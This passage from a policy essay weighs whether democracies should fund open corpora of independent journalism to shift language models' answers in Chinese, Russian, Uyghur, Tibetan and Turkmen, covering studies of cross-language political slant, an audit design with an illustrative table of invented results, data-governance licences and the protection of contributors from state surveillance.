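Taken literally, this objection would rule out nearly all training data, since models also blend novels, newspapers and encyclopedias into answers without naming them. This corpus differs because a government would be paying to change what foreigners read. Since the corpus would be open, journalists and rival governments could at least inspect every article. That would help researchers hold the funder to account, but it would do little for the student, who sees only the model's answer.

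A funder could reduce the problem by naming the source within the articles, for example with "Radio Free Asia, which the American government funds, reported that". A standard notice at the top of each article probably wouldn't work, because programs that remove repeated passages might delete it. Nobody seems to have tested whether models trained on articles with these attributions would repeat them to users. Opinion pieces are easier to deal with, since editors can leave them out.

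### The charge that foreign money means propaganda

Target governments usually make the simpler accusation that foreign-funded journalism is propaganda whatever it reports. When the Trump administration cut Voice of America's funding in March 2025, an editorial in the Chinese state tabloid *Global Times* called the station a "lie factory" that spread "demonising narratives", according to Fortune (2025). It also called the station "a thoroughly biased propaganda poison", Radio Free Asia reported. Beijing accuses Radio Free Asia of "false news", and Hu Xijin, a former editor of the *Global Times*, called the action against it "truly gratifying" (Tandon 2025, *Radio Free Asia suspends operations after Trump cuts and shutdown*).

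Some governments have turned the accusation into law. In 2017 the United States required the company behind RT's American channel to register as a foreign agent. Russia responded within weeks with a law allowing it to give foreign-funded media the same label, which it soon applied to Voice of America and Radio Free Europe. It later required them to attach a long notice to everything they published. Since 2022 Russia has been able to label anyone it considers under foreign influence, even if they have received no foreign money. Radio Free Asia closed its Hong Kong office in 2024 after new laws restricted the press, according to Foreign Policy's *Trump Closes an Important Window Into China* (2025).

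Readers have an interest in knowing who pays for their news, and a corpus's publishers should disclose this voluntarily. But a report's funding doesn't show that it is false. If it did, reports from China's own state media would also have to be considered false.

The stations' supporters make the accusation easier to believe. Tandon reports that Nicholas Burns, a former American ambassador to China, said closing Radio Free Asia would stop the United States "countering Beijing's propaganda". The International Campaign for Tibet, an advocacy group, calls Tibetan-language broadcasts "vital instruments of U.S. foreign policy" in *Unsilenced Voice* (2026). Sarah Rogers, nominated to run the agency that funds the stations, told senators in July 2026 that truth is "America's best tool" in an information war (*Statement of Sarah Rogers*). Reporting can serve a government's foreign policy and still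 be accurate. But a funder who advertised a corpus in these terms would give developers a reason to avoid it and prosecutors a reason to pursue its writers.

### Is the English answer the right one?

Most audits look for slant by comparing a model's answers in another language with its answers in English. Waight and colleagues chose English because it dominates the training data and models seem to use it internally as a bridge between languages. English is therefore a convenient reference point, but the English answers may still be wrong.

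Suppose a model's English answer about June 1989 mentions the killing of protesters in Beijing and its Chinese answer doesn't. A corpus that closed this gap would add a fact. Now suppose the Chinese answer calls China's political system "socialist" and the English one calls it "authoritarian". Closing that gap would replace one description with another, which many scholars prefer but a Chinese reader might reasonably want to see defended. A study that measures only which answer is more favourable to China would count both changes as the same improvement.

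Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, argue that no neutral reference point exists. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. In a new conversation, each model then rated how positive its description was. Asking for descriptions is closer to ordinary use than asking a model for its opinions directly.

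The results depended on both the language and the developer's region. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were mostly more favourable to Chinese, Soviet, Russian and North Korean leaders. Western models also favoured people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. But American models differed from one another. Google's was more favourable than xAI's to people with progressive views, so a corpus could not import a single American view.

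Buyl and colleagues conclude that neutrality is itself a cultural idea, and they decline to call any model biased. This is persuasive for judgements of a politician's character but weaker for factual claims, because whether a court imprisoned someone doesn't depend on the reader's culture. Their method can't separate the two, since a description will score as more negative whether it adds a harsh judgement or a well-documented massacre.

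Models don't always favor the country where their developer is based. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate six world leaders from 1 to 5. All four rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump negatively. Mistral, a French company's model, rated Macron no higher than the others did. DeepSeek was the only model to rate Xi Jinping positively overall, though it rated him slightly below neutral on human rights. It rated him higher in simplified Chinese than in English.

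These tests took place in March 2025, when Trump was president, so American models answering in English were not repeating their own government's line. Their ratings look more like the opinions of much of the Western press, which has its own viewpoint. A corpus that moved Chinese answers towards English ones would probably spread that viewpoint along with any new facts.

A third language can show whether English is unusual. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the models on seven disputes between China and the United States. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They scored answers from −2 (most favourable to China) to +2 (most favourable to the United States). Switching from English to Mandarin moved every model towards China, by 0.84 points on average, while switching from English to Portuguese moved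 them by only 0.12 points.

English and Portuguese answers were thus much closer to each other than to Mandarin ones, which suggests that Mandarin is the exception. But a model may rely heavily on English text when it answers in Portuguese, so the Portuguese answers aren't fully independent evidence. A score of zero, the middle of the scale, means only that an answer favours neither government. It doesn't show that the answer is accurate, because on some questions one government is right.

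The scores also varied by subject. With both languages combined, the American models averaged +0.82 on Taiwan but −1.02 on the role of the dollar, where they leaned clearly towards China. An audit of a few prominent disputes could easily miss differences like this.

### What independent reporting does and doesn't solve

Independent journalism should be less likely than scripted news to replace one state's narrative with another's, because reporters name witnesses and cite documents that other people can check. But a chatbot user usually doesn't see that evidence, so the checking has to happen before an article enters the corpus. Checking can be very difficult. Sophie Richardson of the Network of Chinese Human Rights Defenders told Tandon that some subjects in China may become harder to write about because researchers can no longer confirm what is happening. Satellite images, such as those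 Radio Free Asia uses to follow North Korea's military, allow outsiders to check some claims, but not a claim about what a guard said to a prisoner.

Independent outlets also disagree with one another and criticise the governments that fund them. American-funded stations have drawn complaints from the US government. In June 2025 testimony to Congress, Kari Lake called many of their broadcasts anti-American and pointed to Chinese officials' attempts to influence Radio Free Asia's Mandarin content, according to PBS. Complaints from both Beijing and Washington suggest that neither controls Radio Free Asia, though they don't show that its reporting is accurate or balanced.

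Surrogate broadcasters also have little reason to criticise their funder, because their job is to report on the audience's country. A corpus built only from Radio Free Asia could contain thousands of articles about Chinese police abuses and very few about American ones. Even if every article were fair, a model trained on them would learn much more about China's failings than about America's. The editors would need to add critical reporting on the funding country in the same language.

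The choice of subjects can mislead readers even when the facts are right. Li and colleagues extracted factual claims from Russian and Ukrainian state media and sorted those about Crimea by topic. Among the claims in Russian and Ukrainian, Russian outlets supplied 96% of those about the bridge Russia built to the peninsula, while Ukrainian outlets supplied 68% of those about the Mejlis, the Crimean Tatars' representative body, which Russia has banned. A reader who knew only about the bridge would have a very different picture of Crimea from one who knew only about the Mejlis. The outlets' wording also differed. In English, a Russian outlet wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one wrote that Russia had annexed it.

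A corpus could have the same fault. Four recent headlines on Radio Free Asia's English-language page about Uyghurs concerned China twisting Trump's words, a visit by Xi to Xinjiang, and two American bills on Chinese repression. That is a tiny sample from one page, and repression deserves the coverage. But people in Xinjiang also have schools, harvests, music and hospital queues. Training a model only on such headlines would leave out this ordinary life and leave those subjects to state media. The station's spokesman, Rohit Mahajan, told Tandon that its online audience rose sharply after the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar and that it reports on "things like the weather" as well as politics. Such reports belong in a corpus because they are useful and make it less one-sided.

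Relying on exiles creates another gap. Radio Free Asia's *As Xi lands in Washington, Uyghurs and Tibetans press Trump* (2026) covered the September summit between Trump and Xi by focusing on the hopes of exile advocacy groups. These groups can speak freely, which few people in Tibet or Xinjiang can. But people who fled a government are likely to be more hostile to it than those who stayed, and their knowledge of daily life goes out of date. The travellers Radio Liberty interviewed were likely to be less hostile than those at home, since the Soviet state let only people it trusted go abroad. Radio Free Asia plans to base half its staff overseas, partly to bring its reporters closer to their sources. This should help, though its journalists still can't work openly in Xinjiang.

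Supporters can also reply that a corpus, unlike censorship, adds text and removes nothing. This is true of the training data, but a user normally sees one answer, and giving more space to one account leaves less for others. In Turkmen, the corpus could become a model's main source on some subjects. Developers could make a small corpus more effective by also filtering out state media, but the new text would then replace the old, and the reply would no longer be true even of the training data.

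These weaknesses are reasons to build a broad corpus that draws on several kinds of source and covers ordinary life and the funder's own failures. Even then, nobody could tell from a list of the contents what a model would learn from the corpus.

### A test that covers both countries

In a two-sided audit, auditors would question a model about the funding country and the target country, in both languages, before and after training it on the corpus. For an American-funded Chinese corpus, they could prepare four sets of factual questions: one whose true answers embarrass China's government, one whose true answers reflect well on it, and two matching sets for the United States.

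Auditors should choose facts that the government concerned has admitted or that its own records establish, to avoid arguments about the answers. In its 1981 resolution on its history, for example, the Chinese Communist Party acknowledged that the Cultural Revolution did enormous damage. Official American inquiries have documented that the government let black men with syphilis go untreated for decades in the Tuskegee study.

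Some audit questions should also contain false claims that flatter a leader. When Chang and colleagues told models to view a leader more favourably, the models became more likely to agree with false stories glorifying that leader. They were less likely to accept false attacks, so an audit that used only attacks could miss a slant.

The table shows invented results for a Chinese corpus, as percentages of correct answers. The example assumes that the English answers stay the same after training.

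| True answers that | Chinese, before | Chinese, after: better informed | Chinese, after: substitution | English |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Embarrass China | 40% | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| Reflect well on China | 80% | 82% | 60% | 62% |
| Embarrass the United States | 70% | 74% | 55% | 60% |
| Reflect well on the United States | 62% | 67% | 79% | 79% |
| Average | 63% | 72% | 66% | 69% |

In the better-informed case, the model improves on all four sets of facts, including the Chinese government's achievements. The gain is large for the Chinese government's failures and small for American failures. In the substitution case, the model improves only on facts that embarrass China or flatter the United States, and gets worse on the rest.

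A funder who published only average accuracy could call either case a success, because accuracy rises in both. Judging the Chinese answers by how closely they match the English ones would be worse, because it would favor the substitution case, in which the model merely copied the slant of the English answers. Before training, the two languages differ by an average of 20 percentage points across the four sets. The gap falls to 14 points in the better-informed case and to 3 in the substitution case.

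A country's tilt is its "reflect well" score minus its "embarrass" score. A positive tilt means the model scores higher on a government's achievements than on its failures. The tilt towards China starts at 40 points, falls to 17 in the better-informed case, and reaches −10 in the substitution case. The tilt towards the United States starts at −8, barely moves in the better-informed case, and rises to 24 in the substitution case. A good corpus should bring both tilts closer to zero while raising accuracy.

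The sets would need to be fairly large, because with 50 questions in each, the margin of error on a before-and-after change could be as much as 20 percentage points. With 400 it would be about 7, and somewhat less if the auditors compared answers to the same questions. The auditors would also need a comparison model trained on apolitical text, and should repeat the English questions, since training in Chinese can affect English answers.

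Many political questions have no agreed answer, so the audit also needs a test of opinion. It could use the method of Guey and colleagues, who asked models whether an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, then asked again with "preserve" and "undermine" swapped. If a model's agreement with the two versions is *A* and *R*, each on a scale from −2 to +2, its opinion score is (*A* − *R*) ÷ 2. A model that mildly agrees with both versions scores (1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0, because it has only shown a tendency to agree. A model that mildly agrees with the first and mildly disagrees with the second scores (1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.

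Mistral's model agreed with statements more readily than any other model in the study, yet it had no significant lean towards either country once the researchers corrected for this tendency. Auditors should write such pairs about both governments' policies. If a model's opinions move towards the funder while its factual answers stay the same, the corpus has changed the model's framing without teaching it new facts. If both change, the auditors need to read the answers, because new facts can be a good reason for a new opinion.

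Neither test shows which subjects a model's answers include when the question doesn't name them. A model might answer every factual question about Xinjiang correctly and still mention only camps when asked to describe the region. To check for this, auditors could borrow the approach of Buyl and colleagues and ask the model to describe a person or place. They could then count the subjects in each answer and check whether it attributes disputed claims and notes whether the government denies them.

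People and models from both countries should score the answers. In a study by Guey and colleagues, an American and a Chinese model agreed on 97.9% of the 1,505 free-text answers they scored, so the scorers' nationality may matter less than expected. The choice of questions probably matters more, and the auditors should publish every question after the test.

A funder should run the audit on a small open model before releasing the corpus, while the editors can still change its contents. In the substitution case above, the table indicates that the corpus lacks reporting on American failures and Chinese successes. If the editors added both and the tilt remained, the funder should not release the corpus as a source of independent information.

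## Who should decide what goes into the corpus?

Speakers of a language have the best claim to decide what goes into its corpus, but in contested languages most of them can't safely take part. Ryan and colleagues cite official figures of 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans in China. Anyone there who joined the board of a foreign-funded text collection would risk prison. Those free to join are mostly exiles, who have their own political views.

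Melissa Omino, a Kenyan legal scholar, distinguishes language communities, which keep a language alive, from data communities, which build datasets, according to Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems*. She wants language communities to own the data, not merely consent to its use. In Kenya the two groups can meet in a workshop, but a Uyghur data community would be in Munich or Istanbul and couldn't openly consult most Uyghur speakers.

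### Russian, Turkmen and Uyghur

Russian is not an endangered language, and no group can claim to own it. A Russian corpus mainly needs editors who choose fairly among many outlets. Russian speakers in Riga or Tel Aviv might object to a board of exiled Moscow journalists, but they can complain publicly or build a rival collection.

Uyghur and Tibetan speakers also face pressure on the languages themselves. Ryan and colleagues report that Chinese policy has reduced or ended teaching in minority languages. For these speakers a corpus is partly a way to preserve the language, and its editors would face questions that outsiders shouldn't answer for them, such as whether new articles should call the Uyghur region Xinjiang or East Turkestan. Most Uyghurs prefer East Turkestan, according to Citizen Lab's *Weaponized Words* (2025). Turkmen is an intermediate case. It is the official language of its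 own state, so it needs preservation less, but few of its speakers can write freely.

The World Uyghur Congress in Munich, an umbrella body for more than 30 groups in 18 countries, is an obvious organisation to ask about Uyghur. Citizen Lab calls it the largest body representing Uyghurs. But it is a campaign group, and Beijing has designated it a terrorist organisation. If its name appeared on the corpus, prosecutors in Xinjiang could treat a contributor's essay on farming as aid to a terrorist organisation.

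### Rules that communities have written for their own data

Outsiders have long collected data about Indigenous peoples and kept control of it. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). The University of Auckland's *CARE principles for Indigenous data* explains that collective benefit means designing data systems so that Indigenous peoples gain from them. Authority to control means that Indigenous peoples and their governing bodies decide how data represents them, their lands and their knowledge. The other two principles make the people who handle the data accountable for how they use it and for any harm it causes.

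CARE complements FAIR, an older set of principles that asks scientists to make data easy to find and reuse, by addressing the people the data describes. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) adds that where a community has its own rules, those come first. CARE is guidance, so it binds a developer only if a law, contract or licence includes it. It works best where a community has a governing body that can speak for it, and Uyghurs in Xinjiang have none that is independent of the Communist Party.

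In *Extending the CARE Principles*, the Ukrainian researchers Suchikova and Nazarovets (2025) apply the principles to displaced people and civilians living under occupation, for whom misused data can lead to targeted repression. They would put safety first, which sometimes means publishing less.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, has put similar ideas into its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*. *Kaitiakitanga* roughly means guardianship. Under the licence, people may get access to the broadcaster's language tools if their intentions fit Māori customs and values. Users send text or speech to the tools and get back a result, but not the data behind them. Whatever users submit stays under the control of its own guardians. Te Hiku Media refuses simple open access because most Māori lack the resources to profit from it. It argues in the licence that by just opening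 everything, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally in the modern world."

Te Hiku is a small team that has to judge each request. It gives priority to Indigenous communities and their supporters, according to its page *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*. Judging requests individually suits an organisation that wants to choose its partners, but it would not suit a corpus meant for every large AI developer, since few of them would wait for permission to use a small collection.

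African researchers have tried to keep more of the convenience of an open licence. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) presents the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, or NOODL. Users in Africa and in other countries that the World Bank doesn't class as high-income can use a dataset freely if they give credit and share anything they make from it on the same terms. Users in rich countries must first provide a benefit that the dataset's owners choose, such as money, computing power or training.

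When Tarkowski (2026) reviewed the NOODL licence in *noodl*, only one dataset used it, a collection of speech in Dholuo, which about 5 million people speak in Kenya. Its contributors attended workshops on how to share the collection and chose the licence themselves. Tarkowski likes the idea but doubts that a community could enforce the licence against a company that ignored its terms. He also notes that China escapes the obligations because it isn't on the high-income list. If Uyghur speakers used NOODL, a university in Munich would owe them something for their text, but a state laboratory in Beijing would not.

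A related licence, Esethu, gives easier terms to users in Africa than to everyone else. A Uyghur or Tibetan version could set different terms, such as barring the police and censorship agencies of any country from using the corpus. Such a clause would make the speakers' wishes clear, but a Chinese court is unlikely to enforce it against a Chinese state laboratory.

Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, cares more about who does the work than about licences. Its members include native speakers who translate, label and check the data themselves, so they can catch unnatural sentences and wrong assumptions before they enter a dataset. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment study of Masakhane and two similar projects found that the communities connected by such data often have conflicting interests. Exiles could also prepare and check data themselves, though few have the skills. A member of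 the World Uyghur Congress told Citizen Lab that only a few people in the diaspora have both the knowledge and the motivation to develop Uyghur software.

### How a small group took over Croatian Wikipedia

Wikipedia is the largest test of whether a language's speakers can govern a shared collection of text in the open. Volunteers in each language write most of their own rules and choose administrators, who can block users and restrict who can edit a page. This works well in many languages, but a small group of far-right administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia from at least 2011 until 2020.

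Their version of history favoured the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. Between 2017 and 2020 the encyclopedia called Jasenovac, where the regime murdered prisoners, a "collection and labor camp". It gave deniers' estimates of the number of victims the same weight as historians'. Editors who objected had their changes reversed or their accounts blocked.

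Serbian Wikipedia faced similar pressures from nationalists but avoided capture. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, interviewed people from both projects to find out why. Both encyclopedias were worth capturing, because many people read them and national history mattered to their readers. But the founders of Serbian Wikipedia shared power early, letting anyone become an administrator after a month of editing and appoint others after two. This brought in both liberals and conservatives, who monitored one another. On Croatian Wikipedia, one man was for a time practically the only active editor who could appoint administrators, and the group around him settled matters in private chats.

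Serbian Wikipedia also had written rules for removing administrators, while the Croatian page on administrators still had no dismissal procedure in June 2021. Only people with established accounts could vote on Serbian Wikipedia. The Croatian group used fake accounts to win votes, and one of its allies, whose job was to detect such accounts, eventually fabricated evidence to protect himself.

The study covers two encyclopedias and draws on 15 interviews, and its account of Serbian Wikipedia's early openness comes partly from one of the site's founders. Serbian also has more speakers, so its encyclopedia had more editors to resist a takeover. The explanation is still persuasive because the written rules are public and the differences are easy to see.

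Outside help came very late, although Croatian editors had complained for years through the worldwide Wikipedia community's dispute process. A report for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, concluded that this process had evidently failed and that there was no adequate alternative, according to The Signpost (2021). A corpus needs an appeals panel outside the language community, with the power to suspend an editor while it investigates.

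The Serbian founders' openness would be dangerous for a Uyghur corpus, however, because if anyone could gain authority after a month's work, China's security services could send people to do that work. In September 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven users from mainland China and removed special powers from twelve others, citing fears of infiltration and threats to other users' safety. Citizen Lab reports that Swedish police detained a former World Uyghur Congress spokesman in April 2025 on suspicion of spying on exiles for China. A Uyghur corpus project should copy Serbian Wikipedia's written rules and political mix, but vet anyone who would see contributors' names.

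### Once the text is open, censors can use it too

Community control conflicts with an open licence, because if anyone may use a text for any purpose, speakers of the language can't refuse a use they hate. Chijioke Okorie, who designed NOODL with Omino, complains that organisations funding African datasets usually insist on releasing them without restrictions. Democracies that funded only openly licensed corpora would do the same, making the most important decision before any speaker had joined the board.

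Some advocates of open data objected that NOODL's proposed restrictions would limit access to a public resource. Tarkowski rejects this criticism because NOODL keeps the main features of an open licence. But the advocates have a point about a corpus meant to reach as many models as possible, because each condition gives developers another reason to use something else.

Censors are the hardest case, because text from free countries could give their software the examples of criticism it lacks. Eddie Yang tested how much such text would help. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, explains that Yang used a real program obtained from a Chinese social media company to score the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. Training a censorship model on more of these self-censored posts barely improved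 it, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, made it significantly more accurate.

Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that a censorship model's accuracy falls as repression increases, especially during political crises. Censors therefore have the most to gain from foreign text when they are most worried about protests.

The Hong Kong activist Nathan Law is less worried. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026) argues that the puns and code words people in China use seldom appear on Western platforms, so foreign text is only partly useful for catching them. He also cites simulations in which outside data didn't make up for the bias in domestic data. This is compatible with Yang's result, since foreign text can improve a censorship program and still leave it with gaps. Yang also tested social media posts, and news reports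 would probably help less in recognising an angry joke.

Law advises Chinese speakers on Western platforms to write plainly, so that censors don't collect more examples of coded language. The editors of a corpus could follow the same advice by including plain reporting on protests, which is useful for training a chatbot. They should leave out any glossary of puns that refer to Xi Jinping, because it would help censors more than it would improve the chatbot.

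The danger depends on how much text censors already have in a language. China's censors have vast amounts of Chinese text, including everything exiles publish openly, so a few hundred thousand more articles would make little difference. In Uyghur and Tibetan, where text is scarce, even weather reports could help train a language model. Ryan and colleagues describe a state laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that builds models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. It collects posts in these languages and plans a platform for "public-opinion prevention and control". It also intends to cover countries in China's Belt and Road programme, which could include places where exiles live.

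A corpus would therefore help surveillance most in the same languages where it would most improve chatbots. This is a serious argument against releasing a large Uyghur collection openly, though the state can already read what Uyghurs post on Chinese platforms and copy articles from Radio Free Asia's website. Before each release, the editors should ask what it would add to what the state can already collect. Republishing old news articles would mainly make them easier to use. Transcripts of private conversations, recordings of local dialects and posts labelled by political opinion would give the laboratory something it may not have.

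Editors could require approval for downloads of the riskier material, as Hugging Face allows dataset owners to do. But a state laboratory can apply under another name, and it needs only one approval to get a permanent copy. The requirement would probably keep out more honest developers than determined spies. Te Hiku's approach of offering a tool without its data is safer and would work for a spelling checker or a translator, but it can't supply training text to outside developers. Withholding is the only reliable protection for material that would seriously help a censor.

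### Protecting the people in the text

Publication can harm contributors and the people they write about for years. Chinese police pressure Uyghurs abroad by making their relatives in Xinjiang call and urge them to stop their activism, sometimes with an officer present. Citizen Lab calls this coercion by proxy. A Uyghur writer who is safe in Istanbul may therefore still have good reason to stay anonymous.

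Okorie found that many people who build language datasets use open licences without fully understanding them. The editors should tell a Uyghur contributor, in Uyghur, that the police may legally read and use the text. They could also hold each new piece for three months before release, so that a contributor who changes their mind can still withdraw it completely.

Removing a name doesn't always make a text anonymous. An essay that mentions a village, a school and a brother's arrest may identify its author to any local official. Programs can also compare the style of an unsigned text with signed ones to look for its author. Someone from the region should read each piece for identifying details, and an editor may need to rewrite it.

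People quoted in old articles are even harder to protect, because they agreed to talk to a reporter, not to appear in a dataset. A farmer who complained to Radio Free Asia in 2012 might be in a camp now, or might have a son applying for a government job. With a corpus, a police analyst could search decades of reporting for the farmer's name in seconds. A model trained on the corpus might also memorise the name and repeat it to a user. The editors could replace private people's names with a general description and keep officials' names, since officials' conduct is a matter of public record. Historians would lose some detail, but they can consult the original archive.

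People who ask for text to be removed from the corpus may be acting under pressure. Editors can't check this without endangering someone, so they should agree to requests from contributors and private individuals without demanding a reason. The state could exploit this policy by forcing many people to withdraw their work. If requests suddenly increased, the editors could still honour them, announce how many they had received and look for other sources on the same subjects. Officials shouldn't have the same right to remove accurate reports about their own conduct.

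The project's records and software need protection too. NOODL's designers recommend a form that lists everyone who worked on a dataset and the share each contributed, so that they get credit and a fair part of any benefit. If the Chinese authorities obtained such a form for a Uyghur dataset, they would have a list of people to investigate. The editors should collect as few real names as possible and store them separately from the text.

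In March 2025, senior members of the World Uyghur Congress received an email asking them to test a Uyghur text editor. The program was a copy of a genuine editor by a developer they knew, altered to spy on their computers. Citizen Lab thinks the attackers were probably aligned with the Chinese government. Such attackers could pose as staff of a corpus project, who would regularly ask people to open files and try language tools. The project should therefore accept writing through an ordinary web page and never ask contributors to install anything.

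### Four possible governing bodies

A democracy could entrust the corpus to an existing broadcaster, a foundation that works at arm's length from government, a consortium of states, or a trust run by speakers of the language. The table compares these options.

| Governing body | Independence | Legitimacy among speakers | Contributors' safety | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcaster | Depends on its editorial firewall | Listeners know it, but some see it as its funder's voice | Experienced with sources at risk, but a known target | Poor if one government pays |
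| Arm's-length foundation | Good if officials can't appoint its board | Weak unless speakers have real power in it | Can afford specialist security staff | Good with several funders or an endowment |
| Consortium of states | Protects against one government, but not against interests they share | Weakest, since governments choose for the speakers | Links contributors directly to foreign governments | Money may last, but members can block one another |
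| Speakers' trust | Strong against funders, but open to factions and infiltration | Strongest, though its members are mostly exiles | Knows the dangers well, but has few staff | Poor without outside money |

A broadcaster could start soonest, because it has reporters, archives and editors who read the language. But it would have a reason to favor its own articles over a competitor's, and a single government can stop its work within days, as the shutdown of Voice of America showed. It is therefore better suited to supplying text than to deciding what to include.

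A consortium would spread the cost, but its members would probably bargain over languages and sensitive subjects. A government negotiating a trade agreement with China might prefer to delay releasing the Tibetan corpus. States could instead pay into a foundation and give up any vote on the contents.

A foundation would probably be enough for Russian. Its editors could come from several countries and political backgrounds, and competing outlets would quickly notice if the foundation favoured one of them. For Turkmen, the foundation would need paid advisers who had left Turkmenistan recently, since there may be too few exiles to run a separate trust.

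Uyghur and Tibetan speakers should share control of the corpus rather than only advise on it. The foundation could hold the money, employ security staff and check articles for accuracy, while a speakers' trust owned the rights to new work. Both would have to approve each release. The speakers could then block a release that might help the police, even if the funder wanted a larger corpus, and the foundation could reject an inaccurate article that an exile group wanted to include.

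The trust could also misuse its veto, for example by blocking articles that criticise exile leaders. Its rules should forbid this, and the outside appeals panel should be able to overrule such vetoes. But the panel should not be able to force the release of anything the trust considers dangerous to contributors.

Choosing the trust's members would be difficult because an election among exiles would favour the best-organised groups. Some seats could go to teachers, translators and writers, and some to people chosen by lot from volunteers in several countries. Yang mentions a similar experiment, "alignment assemblies", in which ordinary citizens discuss what they want from AI. Volunteers would need vetting before the draw, and members with family in China might need to serve anonymously.

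A trust also needs somewhere to store its text. In June 2026 a Māori organisation, Te Kāhui Raraunga, announced a storage network for Māori groups that is independent of the New Zealand government (Mathieson, 2026, *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty*). Exiles could build a smaller version, though Māori have tribal institutions that can operate openly in a democracy, while exiles are scattered across countries that Beijing may pressure.

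Even a well-run trust would act on behalf of millions of people who never chose it. It could partly make up for this by confidentially interviewing people who have recently left the country about which subjects they miss and what would put their families at risk. Its founding rules should also limit members' terms and require new elections if people in the country ever become free to vote in them.
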